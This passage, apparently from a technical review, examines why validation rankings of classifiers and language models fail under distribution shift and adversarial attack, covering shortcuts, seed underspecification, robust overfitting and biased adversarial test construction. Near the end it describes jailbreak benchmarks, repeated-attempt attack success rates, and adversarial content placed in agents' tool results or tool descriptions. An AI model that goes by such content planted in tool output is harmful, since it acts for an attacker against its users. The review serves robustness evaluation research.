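Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers looked at too narrow a set of models. Those researchers often compared many architectures at the end of training, but different architectures can behave alike, and the trade-off tends to appear between epochs. To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues took their own Camelyon17 results, kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs, and plotted all the pretrained networks together. The downward trends disappeared and a vertical line remained, as in Wenzel and colleagues' study.

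That is good evidence that the choice of candidates can hide an inverse relation, but much weaker evidence that other datasets have hidden ones. Miller and colleagues did test networks after every epoch, on CIFAR-10.2 and several other shifts, and the checkpoints stayed on the line with R² around 0.99 in most cases. A slight decline among the most accurate checkpoints could escape notice on a plot covering such a wide range, but a developer who missed it would lose little accuracy on the shifted data.

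The count of four in five isn't a reliable estimate of how often rankings conflict either, because researchers already used these datasets to study failures under shift. In Waterbirds, the association between birds and backgrounds is deliberately reversed from training to test. For Waterbirds and the toxic comments dataset, the OOD score is the accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy, while the ID score is an overall average, so some of the conflict may come from changing the measure as well as the data. Yearbook, one of the four, shows a mostly positive correlation between ID and OOD scores.

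Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often inverse relations occur. Their results establish that these relations occur on real data with ordinary training and that a narrow pool can conceal them, but not that they are common. An estimate would require a representative sample of tasks and candidate pools, which neither study has.

Teney and colleagues are more persuasive when they criticize researchers for often discarding every model that isn't close to the best ID score before running OOD tests. They cite a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for ID performance, reached 98–99% with all of them, and reported no correlation with OOD performance. The creators could hardly have found one, because the ID scores barely varied. Similarly, a developer who tests only the top few validation scorers on adversarial data won't learn whether a model two points lower would have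 done much better.

### Subsets and language tasks

Models with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy can do better on a dataset overall but worse on part of it. Teney and colleagues cite Kaplun and colleagues, who found that classifiers with higher ID accuracy did worse on a subset of CIFAR images called CIFAR-10-Neg. If one model scores two points higher than another on 90% of the examples and five points lower on the other 10%, its overall accuracy is still 1.3 points higher. An adversarial test set drawn mostly from that 10% would reverse the ranking.

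In language tasks, whether the relation is positive or inverse has depended on the task. Teney and colleagues found an inverse pattern in results from Gokhale and colleagues on three benchmarks for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The training data for this task contain well-known shortcuts, and the test sets depart sharply from them. The same researchers' question-answering experiments had milder shifts and showed a positive relation. McCoy and colleagues found a vertical pattern when they trained BERT, a language model from 2018, with different random seeds. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary inference examples but varied widely on HANS, a set of sentence pairs written to expose shortcuts.

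All of these experiments used small models fine-tuned for a single task, and today's general-purpose language models may behave differently. The newer results described at the start, on classifiers for malicious users and on text-scoring models, conflict. In 2025, Kay and colleagues concluded from the mixed evidence on shifted data that a validation set from another distribution can't, in general, support reliable model selection. That warning is right in general but too pessimistic for re-collected test sets like ImageNet-V2.

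### Does robustness on ID data predict robustness under shift?

A developer can also attack the ordinary validation examples and choose the candidate that withstands the attack best, rather than the one with the highest clean accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) give evidence on both selection rules in *OODRobustBench*. They tested 706 image classifiers trained to resist attack, 187 of them from RobustBench or other published work, in about 60,700 adversarial evaluations. ID robustness here means accuracy on ordinary test photographs under the kind of attack the model was trained to withstand.

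The tests included 23 dataset shifts, which changed the photographs, for example through blur, fog or a new collection procedure, but kept the same attack. They also included six threat shifts, which used the original photographs with an attack the model hadn't trained against.

Under most dataset shifts, in-distribution robustness predicted robustness on the shifted data with an R² above 0.9. Clean in-distribution accuracy had no evident relation to shifted robustness on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet, because the models traded accuracy for robustness to different degrees. For the same pool of models, how well a validation ranking carries over can therefore depend on whether it ranks them by robustness or clean accuracy.

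ImageNet-A was again an exception, as were noise, fog and high or low contrast. In-distribution robustness predicted robustness to these shifts less well, and the correlation dropped further when Li and colleagues removed the poorer models. The models that broke the trend were mostly strong ones, the kind a developer would be choosing between.

How well robustness carried over to an unfamiliar attack depended on the attack. R² stayed above 0.7 for attacks that still made bounded changes to the pixels, even if the changes were larger or measured differently. Robustness to an attack that changes colours was also predictable. But among CIFAR-10 models trained against the most common type of bounded attack, R² was close to zero for an attack that slightly distorts an image's geometry and for one that limits how different the altered image looks from the original.

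Among the twenty CIFAR-10 models that the paper lists, the one with the best ID robustness, 70.7%, also had the highest average under dataset shifts, 44.4%, so selecting on ID robustness had no regret there. Against the six unfamiliar attacks, however, it averaged only 35.8%. The runner-up in ID robustness averaged 46.7%, so the regret was 10.9 points. A model ranked 70th averaged 46.2%.

The runner-up had the highest clean accuracy of the twenty, so a developer choosing on clean accuracy would have found the best model for unfamiliar attacks. But the twenty are mostly well-known or leading methods, and newer methods tend to do better on both measures, so this one success is weak evidence that choosing on clean accuracy works in general.

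Even when a ranking is reliable, choosing a higher-ranked model may improve robustness very little. For ImageNet models tested on foggy photographs, the fitted slope was about 0.1, so ten extra points of ID robustness corresponded to roughly one extra point of robustness in fog. Models can also fail suddenly in ways the trend line doesn't predict. When Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the photographs, one training method lost 46 points of robustness, compared with an average loss of 9, and its model fell from 22nd on ID robustness to 57th overall.

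### Which pools favour the validation winner?

For bounded pixel attacks, the training recipes in the pool matter most. If every candidate had ordinary training, nearly all of them will score close to zero under attack, so it hardly matters which one the developer keeps. Choosing on validation results is dangerous when the pool also includes adversarially trained models. Li and colleagues tested CARD-Deck, a leading method for images corrupted by noise, blur or weather. It scored 96.5% on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 83.5% under dataset shifts, but 1.0% under attack. A smaller network with standard adversarial training scored 83.4%, 64.6% and 49.4% on the same tests. A developer choosing between these two on clean accuracy would keep CARD-Deck, which is almost 19 points better on shifted photographs but more than 48 points worse under attack.

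If all the candidates were adversarially trained, clean accuracy predicts accuracy on artificially corrupted images better than it does for ordinary models, at least for most of the corruptions tested on CIFAR-10. Under two kinds of random noise, R² between clean ID accuracy and accuracy on the noisy images was about 0.8 for adversarially trained models and nearly zero for ordinary ones. The comparison isn't exact, because Li and colleagues fitted raw accuracies for their own models but took the ordinary models' values from Miller and colleagues, who used the probit scale. When choosing a model for robustness, ID robustness is a better criterion than clean accuracy, provided that the attack in deployment resembles the one used in validation.

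Validation is most likely to pick the better model for a static adversarial set when the set's examples are difficult for the same reasons as ordinary ones and the candidates differ in general ability. The language inference results suggest that validation is less reliable for sets that target a shortcut, because a model may owe part of its validation lead to that shortcut.

How well a ranking carries over also depends on how widely the candidates' scores are spread. Miller and colleagues' pool includes linear classifiers on raw pixels alongside modern networks, while a developer's finalists may lie within a point of each other. Suppose R² is 0.99 across a wide pool, and the finalists' ID scores have only a tenth of that pool's spread on the probit scale. If the scatter around the line stays the same, R² among the finalists is about 0.50, and the chance that a random pair changes order rises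 from 3% to 25%.

On a re-collected test set, those ranking inversions made little difference to accuracy, because every candidate lies close to the line relating validation accuracy to accuracy on the new test set. On Camelyon17, two finalists with the same 95% validation accuracy could differ by more than 40 percentage points in accuracy at the new hospital.

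## Why do models with similar validation scores differ under attack?

A validation score counts correct answers but doesn't show how a model reached them. Two models can get the same score by using different features, and an attack on one of those features will lower their accuracy by different amounts. Chance differences between training runs, the length of training and the decision threshold can also make models with similar validation scores perform differently under attack.

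### Shortcut features

Suppose a classifier can use two features. A sound feature matches the correct label on 85% of inputs everywhere. A shortcut matches it on 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs but only 10% of adversarial inputs, because the people who built the adversarial set chose examples where it fails. A model follows the shortcut on a fraction w of inputs, regardless of which feature is right, and the sound feature on the rest. Its expected scores, in percent, are

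validation = 85(1 − w) + 95w = 85 + 10w

adversarial = 85(1 − w) + 10w = 85 − 75w.

A model with w = 0.2 scores 87% on validation and 70% on the adversarial data. Increasing w to 0.4 raises the validation score to 89% but lowers the adversarial score to 55%. The model loses 7.5 adversarial points for each validation point it gains, so a developer who picks the highest validation score gets the model that uses the shortcut most.

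Now suppose the shortcut still matches 90% of labels after the shift. The score on the shifted data is then 85 + 5w, so each extra point on validation corresponds to an extra half point on the shifted data. A model that always follows the shortcut falls from 95% to 90% but is still the best candidate.

To get a general rule, let s and c be the shares of ID labels that the sound feature and the shortcut match, and let s′ and c′ be the same shares on the shifted data. Each validation point gained by using the shortcut more changes the shifted score by

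(c′ − s′)/(c − s).

For a tempting shortcut, c is greater than s, so the sign depends on c′ − s′. Choosing on validation gives the right model if the shortcut is still more reliable than the sound feature after the shift, and the wrong model if it is less reliable. In the example, the sign changes when the shortcut's match rate falls below 85%. An attack can also damage both features without changing the order of the candidates. If it lowers the sound feature's match rate to 60% and the shortcut's to 70%, every candidate loses 25 points.

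Teney and colleagues prove that misspecification can arise even in linear regression, where adding a shortcut feature lowers the in-distribution loss and raises the out-of-distribution loss if the feature's relation to the label changes enough between the two distributions.

Real candidates also differ in how well they use the sound feature, which moves both scores in the same direction. Suppose their accuracy with that feature has a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and w varies independently with a mean of 0.2. The correlation r between validation and adversarial scores is about 0.64 if w has a standard deviation of 0.02, but about −0.34 if that standard deviation is 0.10. The attack is the same in both cases, so the sign of r depends on how the candidates differ as well as on the shift.

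*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures, backgrounds, rare words and clinical rules of thumb as shortcuts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A model that ignored the ink would probably score lower on validation, because the marks reflect a doctor's opinion, which may draw on information missing from the photograph. But the marks would be absent in a clinic that used the model to help diagnose lesions.

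*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) measured the trade-off in models that detect buses and trucks. When colour matched the label in 90% of the images instead of 75%, the truck score rose by 4.2% on the biased data and fell by 21% on unbiased data. The researchers trained and tested on a separate biased dataset at each level of bias, so the comparison doesn't quite match a choice between candidates on one validation set, and some of the 4.2% may reflect an easier test.

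*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label, can together cause a negative correlation even without shortcuts. Shortcuts can make this worse by overshadowing the more complex, sound features.

Attacks that make tiny changes to pixels can exploit something similar to a shortcut. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and make no sense to people. A follow-up, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), argues that some adversarial examples don't use these features directly and instead exploit blind spots in a particular model's weights. Every candidate trained on the same data can learn its non-robust features, but a blind spot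 in one candidate may be absent from another with the same recipe and validation score.

### Underspecification

In the worked example, validation ranks the candidates backwards but still gives them different scores. If the sound feature also matched 95% of labels everywhere, every candidate would score 95% on validation, whatever its w, while adversarial scores could range from 10% to 95%.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain. Such a pipeline may be able to produce a robust model, but a high in-distribution score does not ensure that it has. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring underspecification by counting the ways to fit the training data that lead to different out-of-distribution predictions.

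D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the idea with a standard epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. In their simulations, the starting value of D determined which parameter values the fitting program returned.

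They found the same problem in large image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. They also fine-tuned a larger pretrained network, BiT, 30 times with different seeds and starting weights for the new layer. The table gives mean accuracies, with standard deviations in brackets, in percentage points. The corruptions are at their highest intensity. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

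| Test | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The correlations between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images were weak, and all their 95% confidence intervals included zero. If r is zero, the earlier formula gives an expected regret, for someone choosing among the 50 ResNets, of about 5.4 points on pixelated images but only 0.7 points on images with changed brightness. Equal validation scores are compatible with either result, so a developer worried about underspecification needs to know how much the seeds differ on the particular test.

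In-distribution differences between seeds can be almost entirely noise. D'Amour and colleagues found that the spread in ordinary ImageNet accuracy was about what they would expect if errors fell randomly among the models, whereas the spread on ObjectNet was larger than that. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT. The seeds in the top 15% on validation were only 0.09% better than average on test data for the same task, so choosing a seed by validation score was little better than choosing at random. The larger version of BERT had much bigger real differences between seeds, so validation scores were more useful for choosing among them.

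Simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable variants. The models' accuracy on British patients was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on non-British patients (rank correlation 0.135).

An adversary can widen the difference between equivalent models. In a theoretical part of the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues analyse networks whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. Two such networks have nearly the same ID error, but a small shift designed against one of them can triple its error while hardly affecting the other. The linear model in the previous section behaves the same way.

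### One hundred BERT models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, give a striking example of underspecification in language models. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. All 100 runs began with the same pretrained weights, and only the starting weights of the added classifier and the order of the training examples varied.

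Accuracy on held-out MNLI examples ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, the set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model using it would conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.

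On pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the 100 models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. Guessing would score 50%. If MNLI scores were unrelated to this accuracy, a developer choosing a model by its MNLI score would get 28% on average, 27 points below the best model. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

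The models varied much less on the other two shortcuts in HANS. On pairs where those shortcuts fail, accuracy ranged from 1% to 14% for one and from 3% to 24% for the other. Every run scored low, so trying more seeds would have helped little. Seeds differed most where some runs had partly learned to use word order and others hadn't.

Later analysis suggests that the differences lie in the models' weights. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the models that did well on the word-overlap pairs and those that did badly lie in separate basins, or regions of low training loss. A developer can't tell from a run's MNLI accuracy which basin it has reached.

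Seeds can also change how much a model uses a social stereotype. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether sentences have similar meanings. They measured the correlation between each model's gender-occupation associations and US employment statistics. It ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models and had little relation to their accuracy on the task.

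### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

If seeds differ so much under attack, a developer might test several and keep the most robust. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) examines whether such an advantage lasts. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten on photographs of Mars, with or without frost. For each network, they took 100 test images and used a verification program to try to prove that no pixel change below a set size could alter the network's answer. Certified robustness is the share of images for which the program succeeds.

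The standard deviation across the MNIST networks was only 0.057 points for accuracy but up to 28.9 points for certified robustness. Across the Mars networks, it was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness. The accuracies were so close partly because Le and Cao stopped each run once it reached a chosen accuracy. Some runs may therefore have trained longer than others, which could account for part of the difference in robustness.

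Le and Cao then split the 100 images from each dataset into two test sets of 50. On MNIST, seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966 for every size of pixel change tested. On the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 0.311. They conclude that developers can't rely on a lucky seed keeping its advantage, and that adding more test data is unlikely to solve the high variance.

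The Mars result is weaker evidence than it looks. At the setting with the lowest correlation, the program certified 62% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points across seeds. A test of 50 images has a standard error of up to 6.9 points, so the two halves could easily rank the networks differently even if some seeds were more robust. With ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. A larger test set might show a lasting advantage for some Mars seeds too. On MNIST, the differences were far larger than the sampling error, and testing seeds for robustness identified the better ones. Developers of AI safety classifiers face the same choice, including when they pick among seeds for Google's Gemini probes.

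Certified robustness also understates how many images are safe. Le and Cao gave the program five minutes per image, and an unfinished proof doesn't mean an attack exists.

### Robust overfitting

Two checkpoints from one training run can also have similar validation scores but differ under attack. This happens in adversarial training, where a program repeatedly looks for a small change δ that makes the model's loss on each training example as large as possible. The training process then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed examples. The aim is to

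minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss, f_θ is the model, xᵢ and yᵢ are an example and its label, and δ must stay within a fixed size limit.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained models become less robust if training continues too long. Robust error, the error rate under attack, keeps falling on the training data. On test data it typically drops briefly after the first cut in the learning rate and then rises. The test uses the same attack as training, so an unfamiliar type of attack can't be the cause of the rise.

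The table compares the lowest robust test error at any checkpoint with the average over the last five epochs, under one common type of bounded pixel attack. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Robust error, best → final (%) | Clean error at the same points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0 → 45.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 → 51.4 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
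| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 → 78.6 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 → 85.5 | 37.0 → 50.5 |

On CIFAR-10, a developer who compares these two points on clean accuracy keeps the later model, which is half a point better on clean photographs but 8.2 points worse under attack. On ImageNet, clean error rises along with robust error, so the same comparison leads the developer to keep the earlier, more robust checkpoint. Across the 12 experiments that Rice and colleagues tabulate, clean error was lower at the end of training in eight and higher in four. Clean validation is therefore an unreliable way to decide when to stop training, though it doesn't always lead to a late checkpoint.

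Rice and colleagues needed only a small validation set to choose a good checkpoint when they attacked the validation examples before scoring the model. They held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and chose the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint in the run.

Larger networks were more robust but still got worse late in training. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, did no better alone than early stopping. Combining early stopping with extra images labelled by another classifier gave the only clear improvement, reducing the robust error to 40.2%.

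*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that some networks can fit adversarial training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data. The result requires, among other conditions, well-separated classes and a suitable limit on the size of the attack. The proof constructs such networks, so it doesn't show that ordinary training will find them.

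### Decision thresholds

Sometimes the less robust classifier separates adversarial inputs well but has its threshold in the wrong place. Suppose classifiers C and D give each message a score and flag it as harmful if the score is above a threshold. Half the messages are harmful, and the scores for each kind of message follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets each threshold to maximise validation accuracy.

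| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ID scores, harmless and harmful | 0 and 4 | 0 and 3.6 |
| Threshold | 2 | 1.8 |
| Validation accuracy | 97.7% | 96.4% |
| Mean adversarial scores, harmless and harmful | −1.5 and 1.5 | 0.8 and 2.8 |
| Adversarial accuracy, same threshold | 65.4% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial accuracy, best threshold | 93.3% | 84.1% |

C has the best validation results but is far behind on the adversarial data, where it misses 69% of the harmful messages. It still separates harmful from harmless messages better than D does, but its scores are lower on the adversarial data, so most harmful messages fall below its threshold. D's scores for harmful and harmless messages are closer together than they were on validation, but its original threshold still lies midway between the two groups.

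C's best threshold on the adversarial data is 0, but using it in practice would be a mistake because C would then flag half of all ordinary harmless messages. A compromise threshold of 1 gives C 84.3% on the adversarial data, about the same as D, but reduces its validation accuracy to 92.0%. If one threshold has to serve both kinds of data, D is the better choice here, even though C ranks messages more accurately.

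D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed for fine-tuning. They then compared two of the classifiers' scores with how often patients actually had the disease. The relation between score and disease rate was almost the same for both classifiers on four familiar camera types, but differed markedly on a fifth type that was absent from the training data. A threshold that suited both classifiers on the familiar cameras could therefore give them quite different error rates on the new one.

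### Telling the causes apart

A developer can test for each cause by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Change the suspected feature without changing the correct label | Predictions change, most often for the candidate that does worse under attack |
| Underspecification | Retrain the same recipe with several seeds | Similar validation scores, but adversarial scores that differ by more than test noise |
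| Robust overfitting | Attack saved checkpoints from one run | Robust test error rises while robust training error falls |
| Threshold | Refit each threshold on a separate sample of labelled adversarial data | The ranking inversion shrinks or disappears |

The threshold and checkpoint tests take the least compute because they need no retraining. A developer can also compare the classifiers without choosing a threshold, by measuring how often each one scores a randomly chosen harmful message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the adversarial data in the example, C does this 98.3% of the time and D 92.1%.

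Ordinary labelled data can reveal a shortcut if the developer has some idea what it is. In the example with w, the shortcut indicates the wrong label on 5% of ID inputs. If the two features' errors are independent, a model with w = 0.2 classifies 68% of these inputs correctly, and a model with w = 0.4 classifies 51% correctly, even though the second model's overall validation score is two points higher. A validation set of 10,000 examples contains about 500 such inputs, enough to detect a 17-point difference easily.

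*UNMASK* (2026) uses this idea to screen text classifiers. It looks at training examples that contain a suspected cue but don't have the label the cue suggests. If the classifier predicts that label significantly more often there than when the cue is absent, the cue goes on to a second test with edited examples. A positive review full of unpleasant words, for instance, may be hard to classify for other reasons. Removing those words while keeping the review positive tests more directly whether they caused the error.

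These tests work best on accurate classifiers. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) found that two accurate image classifiers for the same task involving glasses relied on different features, including different shortcuts. Weak classifiers, such as one for dog breeds, often failed because they had learned too little or confused similar classes, so it made less sense to blame a shortcut.

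In the seed test, D'Amour and colleagues check how large the differences between models are on the new data, whether in-distribution scores predict them, and whether they are systematic. If the scores predict the differences, the candidates weren't equivalent. If the models from all the seeds fail in the same way, the training data or recipe is a more likely cause than underspecification.

More than one cause can be present. For example, changing the seed of the BERT models mainly changed how much they used one shortcut. Comparing two recipes with one run each can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the seed. On the HANS pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, the 100 BERT models' scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs of the same recipe will differ by about 13.5 points on average, so a gap of that size between two recipes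 could easily be due to their seeds.

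## When is the disagreement caused by how the adversarial test was built?

An adversarial test can also rank candidates in the wrong order, although the earlier sections treated its scores as correct. If the validation winner does badly under attack, the developer should check how the testers collected the examples, how hard they attacked each candidate and who graded the answers.

### Examples collected against one model

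Testers usually attack the model that the developer plans to deploy, which is often the validation winner. If they keep only the examples that model gets wrong, it scores 0% on the resulting test, however robust it is.

Suppose candidates A and B each classify 60% of 1,000 difficult examples correctly. The testers run A and keep only the 400 examples it gets wrong, so A scores 0% on the new set. B scores 60% if its errors are unrelated to A's, or 30% if it also misses 70% of those examples. Filtering with B would put A ahead, although the two are equally accurate on the original 1,000. Models similar to the one used for filtering also score lower, because they share many of its errors.

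ImageNet-A, the set of misclassified photographs mentioned earlier, is a simple case. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from public websites and ran two ResNet-50 networks on them. They deleted every photograph that either network classified correctly in any of ten crops, and every one where either network gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each type of confusion could appear and picked clear, correctly labelled photographs by hand. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 photographs to 80. The full set has 7,500, and they estimate that people classify about 90% correctly.

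A newly trained ResNet-50 that was not used in the filtering scored 2.17%. AlexNet, a 2012 network that is much less accurate on ordinary photographs, scored 1.77%. With 7,500 photographs, that difference is less than two standard errors, so the test can barely distinguish the two networks.

A penalty on relatives of the target model, ResNet-50, could explain some of the low scores on ImageNet-A, but not all of them. DenseNet-121, which has a different architecture, also scored about 2%, while ResNet-152, a larger relative of the target, reached 6.1%. DeiT-base, a transformer, reached 28.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that image models share weaknesses, and the low scores across architectures support that conclusion. ImageNet-A is still a poor test for choosing between a ResNet-50 and another network of similar strength. Miller and colleagues also found a bend in their ImageNet-A plot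 at the ResNet-50's accuracy, which suggests that the filter affected the results.

### Changing the target model

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed how much the choice of target model matters by repeating the filtering with 18 language models, including several versions of BERT and its successors. They used two natural language inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

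The AFLite filter trains many simple classifiers on the target model's internal representations of the examples. Each classifier is trained on a random part of the training data. AFLite then removes the validation examples that most of the classifiers label correctly, and repeats the process until few easy examples are left. The remaining examples are hard for a simple classifier trained on the target model's representations.

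Phang and colleagues then ranked 18 separately fine-tuned models on each filtered set. The order changed with the target model, even when they ignored models that shared its pretrained weights. Nearly every model fell several places on the set filtered with its own pretrained version, and none rose. (The weakest models had no room to fall.)

The order changed partly because of bias against the target model and partly because filtering left the scores close together. Most models scored 80–90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest target model. With sufficiently strong targets, scores on both inference datasets fell between about 35% and 45%, just above the 33% expected from guessing, so a few examples could move a model several places. On the multiple-choice sets, where most scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended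 to rank higher, although the exact order varied.

The filter also tended to keep examples whose labels were disputed. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI validation example, and a label became official if at least three of them agreed. The stronger the target model, the less the annotators agreed on the examples that passed the filter. If only three annotators chose the official label, a model that gives the answer the other two chose may not be wrong.

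Test sets that people write to fool a particular model show some of the same bias. For ANLI, an adversarial inference dataset, people wrote examples to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below chance on those two rounds, while most other models scored near chance. Phang and colleagues consider this evidence too thin for a firm conclusion, because they could examine only two models targeted in this way.

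Using several target models may remove most of the bias. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) used several development models to build a safety benchmark of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot comply with requests it should refuse. It then rebuilt the benchmark without the Llama models, and again without the Gemma model. The omitted family's rankings hardly changed, and neither did its attack success rates, meaning the share of attacks, or of harmful requests, for which the attacker gets what they want.

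*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, also reports no significant difference between models from the families that helped filter its questions and other models (p = 0.30). This is weak reassurance because the comparison had 15 models in one group and only three in the other. One group would have had to score higher in at least 40 of the 45 pairings for the result to reach the usual 5% significance level.

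### Attack strength and floor effects

Two attacks can rank the same models differently because one is stronger. For example, *Beyond Accuracy* scored 326 image classifiers with two robustness protocols, which had a rank correlation of 0.64. One protocol combined two older pixel attacks, FGSM and PGD, and the other used AutoAttack. Both divided a model's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy. The average score was 0.20 under the older attacks but 0.04 under AutoAttack, and nearly all models without adversarial training fell below 0.1.

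The table compares three groups with matched models that had ordinary supervised training.

| Group | FGSM and PGD, group vs ordinary | AutoAttack, group vs ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.52 vs 0.12 | 0.68 vs 0.04 |
| A long training recipe (600 epochs) | 0.47 vs 0.12 | 0.05 vs 0.03 |
| Pretraining without labels, then fine-tuning | 0.24 vs 0.16 | 0.07 vs 0.07 |

The long recipe looks nearly as good as adversarial training under the older attacks, but its advantage almost disappears under AutoAttack. This comparison is rough because the groups contain different architectures. The adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack than under the older attacks, so the protocols must differ in more than strength.

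*Beyond Accuracy* prefers the older attacks for its benchmark, citing criticism that AutoAttack changes images too visibly and reporting that almost none of its broader conclusions depended on the choice. For a developer who expects determined attackers, though, AutoAttack provides an important warning about the long recipe. It provides little evidence about which of the collapsed models is best.

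When an attack defeats almost every model, the remaining differences are too small to measure, which is called a floor effect. Suppose two models score 50% and 38% under a moderate attack, which is 0 and −0.3 on the probit scale introduced earlier. A much stronger attack lowers both by three units on that scale, leaving true accuracies of 0.13% and 0.05%. On 500 examples, each model will average less than one correct answer. They will tie about 47% of the time, and the less robust model will score higher about 12% of the time. Under the moderate attack, a test with the same number of examples would almost never rank them in the wrong order.

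Scores near 100% cause the same problem. Before comparing model rankings across 56 benchmarks, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) discarded four that left too little room to separate the models. When attacks rarely succeed, a developer also needs many more examples to tell two models apart.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

A chatbot can refuse a request once and comply the next time, so its attack success rate depends on how many attempts count. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

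1 − (1 − p)^K.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this formula to criticise a published comparison of two attack methods. One method had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts give a 98% probability of at least one success, so the published success rates of 89% and 31% don't show which method was better.

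The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two candidates. Suppose model X always complies with 20% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model Y has a 5% chance of complying with any request on any attempt. With one attempt per request, the attack success rate is 20% for X and 5% for Y. With 50 attempts per request, X's rate is still 20%, but Y's is 92%. The safer choice therefore depends on how many attempts attackers can make.

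Real models can differ in this way. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings of two Llama 2 models, the average success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the most extreme settings. But the success rate over 49 attempts rose as the settings made answers more varied, partly because more requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small one.

### The same attack by another route

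Sometimes both adversarial rankings are accurate but measure resistance to different attacks. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models working as agents that use software tools to complete tasks. They placed identical adversarial content either in the results a tool returned or in the tool's description, keeping the tasks and the definition of success the same.

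The change of location reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%, 95% confidence interval 39.7% to 52.6%), so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only about 0.10. In each of the four groups of tasks (banking, travel, Slack messages and office work), between 38.5% and 57.7% of pairs changed order.

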